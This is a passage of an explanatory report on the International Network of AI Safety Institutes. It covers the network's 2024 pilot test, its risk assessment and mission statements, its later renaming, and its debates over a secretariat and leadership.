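| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed, and tuned to the test | 82.7 |

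The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, and this time the difference was not caused by a bug. The British score is closer to what someone gets by simply asking the model a question, while the American score is closer to what a skilled user can get out of it. If a regulator set a pass mark of 80, the model would pass the American test and fail the British and Singaporean ones, even though all three institutes had done their work properly.

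The difference could be more serious for dangerous abilities, because a tester who makes little effort may report that a model can't help with a cyberattack when a determined attacker could get it to do so. The members thought the level of effort should depend on the purpose of the test, so they did not choose a single level. They proposed reporting a range of scores across different methods. They also discussed preregistration, in which testers write down their method before they see any results.

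In the language test, the model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The US institute had written all its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, so its prompts may explain some of the gap. The members suggested writing examples in each language with help from native speakers. They published no scores by language, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was.

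Evaluators already knew that small changes in method can alter a score. The British institute had run into a similar problem that spring, when its human and software graders disagreed. The more valuable result was that staff from three governments had shared their code with one another and found the cause of a discrepancy within weeks. This would be much harder with an unreleased model, because the logs they need to compare could be confidential.

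The pilot led to a bigger exercise. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. Slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute describe tests in ten languages and list the limits of automated grading among the findings. The Australian department does not list the United States, which had helped lead the pilot, as a participant.

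### Six qualities of a good risk assessment

A risk assessment uses evaluations and other evidence to judge how likely harm is, how bad it would be and what to do about it. The EU AI Office coordinated the members' text on this subject together with the UK, according to the European Commission. In the resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members describe six qualities that an assessment should have:

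| Quality | What the members meant |
|---|---|
| Actionable | It can directly inform measures that reduce the risk, for example by comparing the risk with a threshold |
| Transparent | Its methods and results are open as far as possible, with allowances for safety, privacy and commercial secrets |
| Comprehensive | It uses several methods and connects them to real harms, including the effects of wide adoption |
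| Multistakeholder | Companies, academics, civil society and governments contribute, along with experts on the risk in question |
| Iterative | Assessors repeat it regularly, both before and after a model's release |
| Reproducible | Independent evaluators can repeat and check it, as far as possible |

Few people would object to any of these, which made agreement easier but also limits what the statement can do. The members suggested comparing risks with "tolerance levels or thresholds" and asked for assessments at "regular intervals", but they did not specify the levels, thresholds or intervals. They also did not decide which risks should come first or who should do the work, and each member remained free to adapt any assessment to its own laws.

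The statement has no steps or dates that would amount to a plan, although NIST advertised it as "including a plan for advancing International Network alignment". The Network's members say they are "committed to building on" the six qualities, and that this "may" involve joint risk assessments. NIST did say experts at the meeting would be asked how to put the approach into practice and would help build a roadmap.

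The missing thresholds matter more than the missing timetable, because two governments could follow all six recommendations, get the same score for a model and still apply different pass marks, as in Gregory Allen's example of the EU and the United States. Ten governments with such different laws were unlikely to agree on thresholds in their first month of working together, and any threshold adopted in November 2024 might soon have needed revising.

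Some of the qualities also conflict. To make a test on weapons reproducible, an institute has to give other evaluators its questions and methods, but publishing them could help the people the test is meant to guard against. The members acknowledged that sensitive information needs special handling but left the details open. One solution could be for a group of trusted institutes to check one another's work without publishing it. The pilot had shown the value of that kind of checking, though only on harmless material.

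### The American taskforce that was not part of the network

In the same fact sheet, the US government announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Jackson listed it among the "key outcomes of the conference", but no other country belonged to it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the US institute chaired the taskforce, and its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department members included the National Security Agency, and the Energy Department members included ten national laboratories.

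The taskforce would study whether AI models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, or attacks on critical infrastructure. It would also study conventional military capabilities, which do not obviously fit a network whose founding text refers to "commercially and publicly available" systems. Its members planned to develop new tests, assess risks together and attack models to find their weak points.

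Three governments had used public questions on school maths and reading for the network's own test, while the American agencies planned to work together on weapons-related testing. Much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons is secret, so the United States had good reason to do this work at home. But other members could therefore expect to see little of the most important American tests.

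### What the speakers said

Raimondo spent much of her keynote on unemployment, which was outside all three tracks. In her prepared text, she warned of "widespread unemployment" and asked for AI to develop at a pace that gives workers time to adjust. She also raised the possibility of human extinction. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the extinction warning a few days later in *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, arguing that the dangers were too great for "blind trust in America's AI companies".

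Amodei, who ran one of those companies, went further than his hosts on regulation. "We absolutely have to make testing mandatory," he said, according to GovTech, though he added that governments had to be careful how they did it. The institutes still relied on voluntary access. Amodei also argued that safety research often improves the technology, citing work on making models easier to explain.

Poon, from Singapore, was more worried about countries missing out on AI. He said his government took safety seriously but was also "mindful of the missed use of AI", and he suggested trying promising technology on a small scale before using it widely. O'Brien and Ortutay (2024) reported in *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* that he also wanted countries to help one another, including developing countries without the resources to study AI safety themselves.

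### Doubts about the host

Trump had promised to repeal President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He hadn't explained which parts he disliked or what he would do with the US institute, and his transition team did not answer O'Brien and Ortutay's questions. The members were therefore starting work while the future of the US institute, their chair, was uncertain.

Haven (2024), a technology policy fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, called the network's position precarious in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, citing Trump's record of abandoning international agreements. To keep American support, she advised the network to concentrate on the most extreme risks, such as AI that helps people build weapons. She expected Elon Musk, then an influential Trump adviser, to care much more about those risks than about deepfakes. The organisers' opening programme fit poorly with this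 advice, since all the research money they announced was linked to synthetic content.

The organisers responded by stressing bipartisan support. Elizabeth Kelly told Axios that Republicans and Democrats had both voted to fund it. Raimondo told the audience that "this room is bigger than politics", but neither she nor Kelly could speak for the next administration. Asked whether the United States might pull out of the Paris summit, the French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, said only that "everyone will be invited".

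Others were calmer. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis told O'Brien and Ortutay that there was no reason to expect "a 180" in the institute's work. Trump had signed executive orders on AI in his first term, and some of those policies had continued under Biden. Industry groups also wanted Congress to preserve the institute.

West was right that the institute would survive. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. But its mission shifted from advancing the science of AI safety towards evaluating and enhancing American innovation. The sceptics also had reason to worry about its work with other countries, since by then the second joint test had gone ahead without the United States among its listed participants.

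## What does the mission statement commit the members to?

The mission statement commits the members to very little. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets out plans to work together on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, but qualifies every plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members issued it on 21 November 2024, the second day of the San Francisco convening.

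### Institute heads instead of national leaders

The Seoul Statement came from "world leaders", while the San Francisco mission statement came from "the leadership of our respective AI safety institutes and offices", who described their organisations as technical. The head of an institute can direct only their own staff and budget, whereas a prime minister can find money for a project or ask parliament for a law. Australia and Kenya did not yet have an institute.

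This made little legal difference, because neither text was binding. The institute heads worded theirs as cautiously as the leaders had. They used "aim", "intend", "plan" and "hope", and avoided "agree", "shall" and "commit". They used "will" twice, both times for benefits they expected from the work.

The political difference was larger. A leader who abandons the Seoul Statement reverses a position taken publicly with ten others, whereas few people would notice if an institute dropped a research plan. But institute heads knew what their staff could do and which contracts with companies limited what they could share. They could also revise their plans without reconvening the eleven leaders. About a year later, they changed the network's name and focus at a technical meeting in San Diego.

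In the mission statement, the members said they were "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement. In doing so, Kenya's representative endorsed a document that Kenya had not signed in May.

### A forum with four priorities

The members intended the network to be "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". A forum lets separate bodies compare their work and does not need testers or computers of its own. The members gave the network no power over the institutes.

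The members hoped to reach "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" through the network. A mitigation is anything that reduces a risk, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. The word "technical" limits this goal, because two institutes could agree on how well a filter works while their governments disagree about whether that is good enough.

The members planned to start with four areas:

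| Area | Planned action | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results | "as appropriate", for the sharing |
| Testing | Work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint tests and sharing results from domestic evaluations | "as appropriate" |
| Guidance | Facilitate shared approaches, such as to interpreting tests | "where appropriate" |
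| Inclusion | Engage countries in all regions and at all levels of development by sharing information and tools | "where appropriate" |

The first three areas match the three jobs of a safety institute. The members committed to doing research without qualification and qualified only the sharing of results. The commitment to joint testing is weaker than it looks. The members wrote that their work "may" include it "as appropriate", so they could have gone years without a joint test and still acted consistently with the text.

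The mission statement covers guidance in one short sentence, and its only example is interpreting tests. The example is sensible, because a government that received only one of the three conflicting reading scores from the pilot test would have needed help to understand it.

The passage on inclusion is almost as long as those on the other three areas combined. The members hoped to help "a diverse range of actors" take part in the science and practice of AI safety. They did not name a country, promise any training or say which tools they would share.

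All four plans also had to be "in line with our mandates", so no institute was required to do anything its own government had not authorised. The members did not say who would decide what was appropriate, so in practice each could decide for itself.

### What changed after Seoul

The members kept much of the Seoul Statement, but they dropped several activities and gave more attention to countries with less experience of AI.

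| Subject | Seoul Statement, May 2024 | Mission statement, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Strengthening one another's capacity | Research with the wider scientific community |
| Joint testing | Exchanging evaluations and data sets, or creating them together | Joint testing exercises and common best practices |
| Shared results | Information on models' capabilities, limitations and risks | Results from research and domestic evaluations |
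| Interoperability | For technical methods and overall approaches | For principles and best practices |
| Incident monitoring | Listed | Absent |
| International standards | Promoting their development and adoption | Absent |
| Research security | Listed | Absent |
| Reporting progress | Intended | Absent |
| Culture and language | Absent | Recognised as important |
| Countries at all levels of development | Benefits of AI shared "equitably around the globe" | The same hope, plus shared tools and help to take part |

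The members may have left out some of these topics only to keep the mission statement short. They affirmed the whole Seoul Statement, so they did not need to repeat it, and they described the four areas as a first step. The omission of standards is the easiest to explain this way, since standards are often based on common best practices. Institutes that already handled confidential models may also have taken research security for granted.

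The omission of incident monitoring is harder to explain by the statement's brevity. Monitoring is a separate job from testing because it deals with harm after people start using a system. It requires reports from companies and users, which most members had no power to demand. The institute heads may have left it out because they lacked the authority to promise it. It is also missing from the list of shared practices that the network published in February 2026.

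The mission statement drops the earlier plan to "report progress". This matters because regular reports would have let outsiders follow the work even without targets.

They also left out "reciprocity", one of the principles in the UK Government's text of the Seoul Statement. It was always an awkward principle for such unequal members.

Ministers had already raised the point about culture and language in their wider Seoul statement, which Kenya did adopt. The members added it to the network's own text, where it had practical consequences for testing, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

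### What the members left out

Neither the mission statement nor the members' joint statement on risk assessment set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The members did not say, for example, how much help with a biological weapon would make a model too risky to release, or how they would respond if a test found such a model.

The members put no duties on companies in the mission statement and did not mention companies or developers, although nearly all the models they hoped to test belonged to companies. The closest they came was to call their institutes crucial in "guiding the responsible development and deployment of AI systems". They did not say whether they expected developers to hand over models before release.

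The statement has no deadlines, budget or rules for making decisions. The members did not mention the research money announced that week. They also did not specify how many joint tests they wanted, or when the first best practices should be ready.

### Was this modesty sensible?

There is a good argument that technical bodies should not have promised more. The ten members had very unequal mandates. They ranged from an EU office that enforced a law to a single Kenyan envoy, so a duty that all of them could accept would have had to suit the member with the least authority. If the members had tried to set thresholds, scientists would have been deciding how much danger the public should accept, which is a job for elected governments. A text without duties also let the members start work at once, before all the institutes had hired their staff.

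The argument against a plan like this is that nobody can fail at it. Even if the network had published only one short paper a year, its members could have said that they had advanced research and shared what was appropriate. A parliament deciding whether to keep funding an institute would have had no agreed way to measure the network's success, and supporters could not have pointed to a target the members had met.

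The first argument explains why the mission statement sets no thresholds and places no duties on companies, but not why it includes no deliverables. In their agreement of April 2024, the British and American institutes had planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Three of the network's ten members had just finished a joint test, and all ten could have promised something similar, such as one a year with published results, without new powers or asking any company for access.

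### How "safety" left the names

The two largest institutes soon dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department complained in its announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

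The two governments then tried to rename the network too, when its members met in Vancouver in July 2025 alongside a machine learning conference. According to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, the United States proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and the United Kingdom proposed "Security", each matching its own institute's new name. Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected, and the members put off the decision until their December meeting in San Diego. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) also reports that opposition blocked a new name, and adds that the members agreed to keep collaborating despite their diverging national approaches.

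Both reports drew on the head of South Korea's institute, so they may not be independent. THE AI also places the Paris summit in May 2025 instead of February, so its other details may also be wrong. But the basic story is plausible, because all three objectors had institutes with "safety" in their names and the two proposals were for different words.

In December the members settled on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, later shortened to NAAIMES. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that MLex, a news service on regulation, had seen a draft document explaining the change as a "re-focus". The next day the British government confirmed the name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, saying the new focus reflected "long-term priorities and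 pace of AI development".

That explanation is weak, because AI was also developing quickly in November 2024, when the members put safety at the centre of the mission statement and used the word ten times outside the names of organisations and documents. The UK government's release on the new name used "safety" only in the network's old name. The new name was probably a compromise, since it avoids "safety", "security" and "standards" and describes work that every member could support. No public account explains how the three objectors came to accept it.

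In May 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 outside organisations now called the NIST AI Consortium, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as a continuation of the shift under President Trump. But one of the consortium's six task groups works on chemical and biological security. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had "safety" in their names in July 2026.

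The American body changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the body's new name, which now heads its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The order probably led to the new name, since the dates are so close.

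CAISI, as the American institute is now called, is still responsible for testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but the US government's stated aims for its dealings with other countries have changed. In the mission statement, the American institute joined the others in hoping that AI would benefit "all of humanity". In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said CAISI took part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI's listed tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. The Biden administration had also hoped to influence foreign rules, but it presented this as cooperation.

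The new names can confuse readers because some sources use them for the network's early work. In February 2026, NIST wrote that CAISI had founded the network in November 2024, though no body had that name until seven months later. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources now credits the joint language test of February 2025 to the network under a name the network didn't take until December 2025.

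### How much of the 2024 mission survives?

The members do not appear to have published a new mission statement by November 2026. The closest equivalent is a short account of their purpose in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post on the institute's website. According to the post, the network exists to build "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating advanced AI capabilities", so that people can trust AI and adopt it with confidence. The members repeated this account almost word for word that July in their first best practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

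Of the commitments in the mission statement, the one on testing lasted best. In February the members listed eight areas of consensus, including setting a clear objective before a test, letting others repeat it and reporting how uncertain the result is. In July they turned some of this into instructions for automated tests, in which software grades the model's answers. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may word their questions differently for different models to find out the most each can do. They should also check the software's grades against human judgement on a sample of answers. These instructions address the problems behind the conflicting scores in the pilot.

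The July document also provides the guidance the members had planned, 20 months after the launch, but its scope is narrow. The members excluded the interpretation of results, which was the only example of guidance they had given in 2024. They also left out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. A government can learn more about danger from these than from a multiple-choice test. The members said they might cover such subjects later and planned to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

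The intended readers also changed. In 2024 the institutes wanted to help "governments and society" understand the risks of AI, but they wrote the July document for third-party evaluators, who test models for customers that include businesses deciding whether to adopt one.

In February 2026, the members still had not settled what "as appropriate" meant for research, and they listed what evaluators should share or withhold as an open question. In July, Canada's institute proposed that evaluators be open about the purpose and method of a test but withhold weapons-related or cyber data sets and details of how testers had broken a model's safeguards. This proposal is more useful than the 2024 wording because an evaluator can apply it to a particular file.

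The United States had meanwhile become less open. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The mission statement did not prevent this, since each member could decide which results were appropriate to share.

The commitment to a shared understanding of "risks and mitigations" has weakened the most. The network's new description of its purpose is about measuring capabilities and contains neither word. In February 2026 the members left open whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Measuring capabilities is still useful for safety, because judging a danger requires knowing what a model can do. But in 2024 the members also planned to work on how to reduce risks,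 and that is no longer part of their stated purpose.

The members have kept their commitment to inclusion in part. One of their eight areas of consensus is that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. The French institute's paper on what to test first when time, computing power and expertise are short, published in July 2026, could help a country with a small team. But the members no longer mention countries at all levels of development when they describe their purpose, and the network still had the same ten members in July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. She suggested linking the institutes' work to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which all 193 UN member states set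 up. That would involve far more countries than ten institutes could easily reach by themselves.

On 9 November 2026, leaders of nine countries returned to several of the missing subjects in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They recognised the network's role in making evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and supported closer alignment on how to classify and report serious incidents. The developers also committed to disclosing their models' known risks. Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed, but the network's other six members, including the United States, did not.

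## Why did the network start without a secretariat?

A secretariat is a permanent staff that organises an international body's meetings, keeps its records and continues its work between meetings. The network started without one, and its members have never publicly explained why. No known source shows that they decided against having one. The American and British governments were already doing the organising, so the members probably felt able to launch first and leave the question for later.

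### What a secretariat does

Most of a secretariat's work is routine. Before a meeting, someone has to find a date that suits ten governments, circulate drafts and collect comments. Afterwards, someone has to record what the members agreed and remind them of what they promised. Companies, journalists and other international bodies also need an address to write to.

*Safer together*, an article by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy website, lists tasks a secretariat could do for the network. Some are administrative, such as organising meetings, handling the admission of members, raising money and drafting terms of reference (the written rules a group works under). Others, such as aligning the institutes' research agendas and standardising their evaluations, would need staff who understand the science.

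Adan and colleagues suggested that the network could also have a clearing house once it was more established, to pass sensitive information between institutes over secure channels. They compared this with the way governments' financial intelligence units exchange information.

A small group can do a lot of a secretariat's work itself. The three institutes in the pilot test, for example, coordinated through weekly meetings. That is harder with ten members. Canberra is 14 to 16 hours ahead of Washington, so there is no time of day when all ten are in the office.

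### What the record shows

Neither the Seoul Statement nor the mission statement mentions a secretariat. The best official evidence is the American fact sheet of 20 November 2024, the day the San Francisco meeting opened. NIST announced in it that the US institute would be the network's first chair, the member that leads its meetings and agenda. It added that members would discuss "additional details of governance, structure, and meeting cadence" at the meeting. The network therefore had a chair before its members met to discuss how to run it, although they may have agreed on the chair privately beforehand.

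Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues reported that the network had no secretariat and that the UK and US institutes did the work of one, sometimes with help from government departments. The US Departments of State and Commerce, for example, were supporting the meeting. The UK institute, which had the most money, had "played a central supporting role across projects". National governments paid for all of this directly, so the network had not needed funds of its own.

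No public minutes, terms of reference or first-hand account appears to record what the members said about governance in San Francisco, and the mission statement they issued on the second day does not mention it. They may have considered a secretariat and rejected it, postponed the decision, or never raised the idea.

"Structure" was on the agenda, but that does not prove that anyone raised a secretariat. Slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute have a heading for the network's structure, which lists only the three tracks of work on synthetic content, testing and risk assessment. The slides name the United States as the chair country but do not mention any central staff, so at least one member could describe how the network was organised without mentioning a secretariat.

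Postponement seems the most likely of the three. Two groups of outside experts had just published proposals for a secretariat, and both had recommended using the San Francisco meeting to formalise the network's coordination, so the organisers had probably heard of the idea. The government holding the chair also had only two months left in office, which made it a poor time to set up anything permanent. Some of the institutes' directors may also have been absent, because according to THE AI, a South Korean trade publication, all the directors first met as a group at the Paris summit three months later.

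Because the network had no record-keeper, its members give different dates for the launch. The Korean slides give 20 November 2024. In its mission statement, dated 21 November, the network says its members gathered "today" to launch it. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, a list of its international activities, has the mission statement under 20 November. The one-day difference hardly matters, but the same gap in the records also leaves it unclear what the members decided about governance.

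### How members made decisions

CSIS wrote before the convening that the network had a "horizontal" leadership and a "consensus or opt-in only voting structure by default". Under consensus, a group acts only if no member objects. Under an opt-in rule, members that want to act can go ahead, and the others stay out without blocking them. "By default" means that nobody had chosen these rules, which applied because the ten governments had not agreed on any others.

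The members seem to have kept to something close to consensus on matters that affected all of them, and to voluntary participation in research. For example, objections from three members delayed a decision on the network's name from July to December 2025. In research, three of the ten members ran the pilot test. Nine, all except the United States, took part in the second joint test and supported the final research agenda on synthetic content.

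CSIS thought consensus fostered goodwill but could make it hard for the group to do anything meaningful together. The dispute over the network's name supports both points. The two most powerful members could not impose their choice on the others, and the name took five months to settle.

The opt-in rule was more useful because a member that lost interest in a project did not delay the others. It also has a drawback that CSIS did not mention, which is that members cannot rely on any particular member's help if each can stay out of any project. A network for sharing evidence about AI models loses a good deal when the country with most of the leading developers stays out.

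### The proposals of autumn 2024

Three outside groups suggested better arrangements before the convening. The Future Society compared three kinds of secretariat, Adan and colleagues proposed a fourth, and CSIS proposed a rule for deciding who should lead.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating secretariat | Each member in turn, as in the G7 | No member dominates | Knowledge gets lost at each handover |
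| Secretariat fixed in one country | A permanent office, as at the World Bank | Stable staff and long-term plans | Other members may suspect bias |
| Secretariat in an international organisation | Staff at a body such as the OECD or the UN | Neutral ground and shared funding | Slow procedures and a broader focus |
| Small core with rotating seats | The UK and US, with one to three others | Continuity with some turnover | Two governments remain essential |
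| Influence according to contribution | The members that put in the most | A reward for investing | Little say for small members |

The Future Society identified the drawbacks of its own three models. The drawbacks of the small core and of influence by contribution are inferences from how those two proposals would work.

A rotating secretariat is the fairest option in principle. In *Safer together*, The Future Society thought each host could bring its own expertise, but warned that priorities would drift as hosts changed and that the network would suffer "memory loss". Some members also lacked the staff to do the job. If the ten members had taken a year each, Kenya would eventually have had to run the network with a single envoy and no institute. Each member would also have waited nine years between turns, and most of the staff who remembered its previous turn would have left by then.

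A fixed office would have avoided the handovers, but the members would have had to choose a country to host it. Adan and colleagues saw a case for the UK institute because of its resources, and for the American one because most of the advanced AI companies were in the United States. Both governments were already claiming to lead on AI safety, and neither would have wanted the other to host the office. The Future Society worried that members outside the host country might feel that the host set the priorities, and that some regions might not take part fully.

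Putting the secretariat inside the OECD or the UN would have avoided a contest between London and Washington. The Future Society listed other advantages, including legal immunity for the institutes, contact with countries that have no institute, and a way to split the costs, for example in proportion to the size of each economy. It also warned that an international organisation might respond slowly to a new danger and give less attention to the most advanced models, and that secrecy concerns might make it harder for companies to share access to their systems through one. Membership would have been a problem too, because Kenya and Singapore did not belong to the OECD, and a UN office would have had to answer to China and Russia as well as to the network's ten members.

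Adan and colleagues designed their proposal to change as little as possible. Representatives of the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent places, and one to three other members with established institutes would join them temporarily. This small group would organise meetings, help the institutes cooperate and give other international bodies a clear point of contact. It would not become an "independent power center". Adan and colleagues noted that secretariats often start small and grow, so the members could expand the group later.

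Because Australia and Kenya had no institute, at most six members besides the United Kingdom and the United States could have filled the two rotating seats. With one-year terms, each of the six would have served one year in three. That is frequent enough for people to remember how the job works, so this rotation would have been better than passing the whole secretariat around ten members.

CSIS cared more about which members deserved power than about who handled the administration. In the long run, it wanted each member's say to grow with the time, money and expertise it contributed. It expected this to favour the American and British institutes and give other governments a reason to invest more. It doubted that rotating the leadership would achieve much, because each leader would put its own country's interests first during its turn.

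Under this idea, it is hard to decide what counts. Money is easy to add up, and Britain would have ranked first by that measure. But a formula based on budgets or staff numbers would not show that a Kenyan expert who finds that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili may add more than another ten testers in London. The proposal also doesn't say who would organise the next meeting, so the members would still have needed a volunteer or one of the other four arrangements.

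### For and against doing without

The members never explained why the network had no secretariat. The arguments for not having one come from outsiders or are inferences from how the network worked.

The strongest explanation is the short timeline. The members launched the network about two months after the US government named them. Setting up even a small secretariat in that time would have required ten governments to agree on its location, staff, tasks and budget, while several were still hiring for their own institutes.

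Funding would also have raised a legal problem. Adan and colleagues thought that members might eventually pay contributions according to a formula, as members of some international organisations do. US practice requires a binding agreement for obligations to pay costs, so a compulsory fee would have pushed the members towards the sort of treaty they had avoided in Seoul. Adan and colleagues suggested starting with voluntary contributions, which would have avoided this problem. They were also open to the network taking money from companies and charities for particular projects, if it had stricter transparency rules.

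The argument from cost is weaker than it looks, because the American and British institutes had to do the work a secretariat would have done. If an institute of 25 people has two of them arranging the network's meetings, it is using 8% of its staff on work to which the other members contribute nothing. A shared fund would have spread the burden, and Adan and colleagues thought it could also pay for members that could not afford to take part. Kenya is the only member missing from the list of governments represented at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The department gave no reason, so Kenya's absence may have had nothing to do with money.

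The arguments for a secretariat also come from outsiders. Adan and colleagues thought it would relieve the institutes that were informally keeping projects going, and would carry work over from one meeting to the next. The Future Society warned that relying heavily on a partner institute was risky, since a political shift or diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation. It was writing about institutes that specialise and leave whole subjects to one another, but relying on one institute to organise everyone's meetings carries the same risk.

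A neutral point of contact would matter most in an emergency. The Future Society hoped the network could one day coordinate a fast international response when an AI system failed or was hacked, with agreed procedures for sharing data and emergency communication. An institute that discovered such a problem would need to know whom to call, and the chair would be a reliable contact only if the post was filled and the two governments were on good terms.

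In 2024 the network's ten members had promised only modest cooperation, such as publishing papers and meeting every few months. One or two institutes could volunteer to organise this, so the network could reasonably start without a secretariat. The greater risk was that the volunteers might stop. The members would find it much harder to rely on volunteer organisers if they wanted to run an emergency line, or a system in which each country accepts the others' test results.

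### When the American administration changed

That risk became real within two months. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and Elizabeth Kelly, who chaired the network as director of the US institute, resigned soon afterwards. THE AI reported that the United States remained the chair country but that Kelly's post stayed vacant. In Paris that February, the directors formally raised the need for a new chair, and Oliver Ilott, the director of the British institute, said he was interested. They did not choose him until their meeting in Vancouver in July, and his term was to begin in November.

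The Korea AI Safety Institute also says the chair was undecided from the Paris summit until July. THE AI had interviewed the head of that institute, so the two accounts may share a source. If they are right, the network had a chair country for most of its first year but no person serving as chair.

The members kept working anyway. They published a blog post about their joint testing on 11 February 2025, and the evaluation reports from their second and third joint tests on 18 July, according to the dates in Japan AISI's list. The third test dealt with AI agents. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Singapore led one of its two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cyber security. Australia contributed to both strands through four organisations, including a university institute and a private security firm.

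The United States led none of these projects, which largely explains why they survived. The members had already divided the work among themselves, so most of it did not go through the chair. A secretariat in Washington would probably have made the gap worse, because its staff would have answered to an administration that was still deciding what to do with its own institute.

Some of the plans from San Francisco are harder to trace. In November 2024, NIST wrote that the members would discuss shared principles for reducing the risks of synthetic content and hoped to share an agreed view at the Paris summit. The members do not appear to have published any such principles. On 9 July, the head of the Korean institute told Yoo (2025, *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*) that delegates would present findings from all three tracks in Vancouver. The papers the Australian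 department lists from that meeting cover synthetic content and testing, but not risk assessment, the third track. The members may have discussed risk assessment privately, or the work may have slowed after the United States stopped pushing it.

American participation also fell, although the United States still sent a representative to Vancouver. A secretariat could hardly have changed the administration's priorities or made it take part in a test. It could have arranged a decision on the chair before July, but the delay may have been as much political as administrative. The Commerce Department did not settle the US institute's future until June 2025, and the other members may have preferred to wait until they knew whether the Americans wanted to keep the chair.

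The members were also lucky that the British institute wanted the job. It had the largest budget and already led much of the testing. Kim Myung-joo, the head of the Korean institute, welcomed the handover, telling THE AI that Britain had "been leading collaborative testing" on several tracks. CSIS had recommended roughly this arrangement, in which the member that contributed the most would lead. If the British government had lost interest in the same winter as the American one, there would have been no obvious replacement.

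### From chair to coordinator

In July 2025, Yoo reported that the United Kingdom would take over the network's leadership after November. The handover went roughly to plan, although the role had changed by then. On 8 December, Hersey and Yoo reported that the network had made the British institute its coordinator, and the UK government confirmed this the next day.

By then Adam Beaumont was interim director of the British institute. The government's announcement does not mention Ilott and gives the role to the United Kingdom rather than to a named person. This is a sensible arrangement after Kelly's departure, since a country can replace an official without another election, but there is no public sign that the members made the change for that reason.

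No published document explains how a coordinator differs from a chair. "Coordinator" suggests someone who helps the others work together rather than someone in charge of them, and Beaumont described the institute's focus as "supporting partners" in developing ways to test AI. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made the role sound more like the earlier one of chair, promising that "we'll lead from the front".

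The meetings themselves give a better idea of how the network managed:

| Date | Place | Held alongside | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | No other event | US chair |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | US as chair country, with the post vacant or about to be |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | ICML, a machine learning conference | US as chair country; Ilott chosen |
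| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS, an AI research conference | UK named coordinator |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | UK coordinator |

The members also planned to meet at the AI Impact Summit in India in early 2026. Even without that meeting, the average gap between meetings was five months, slightly shorter than the six months CSIS had suggested.

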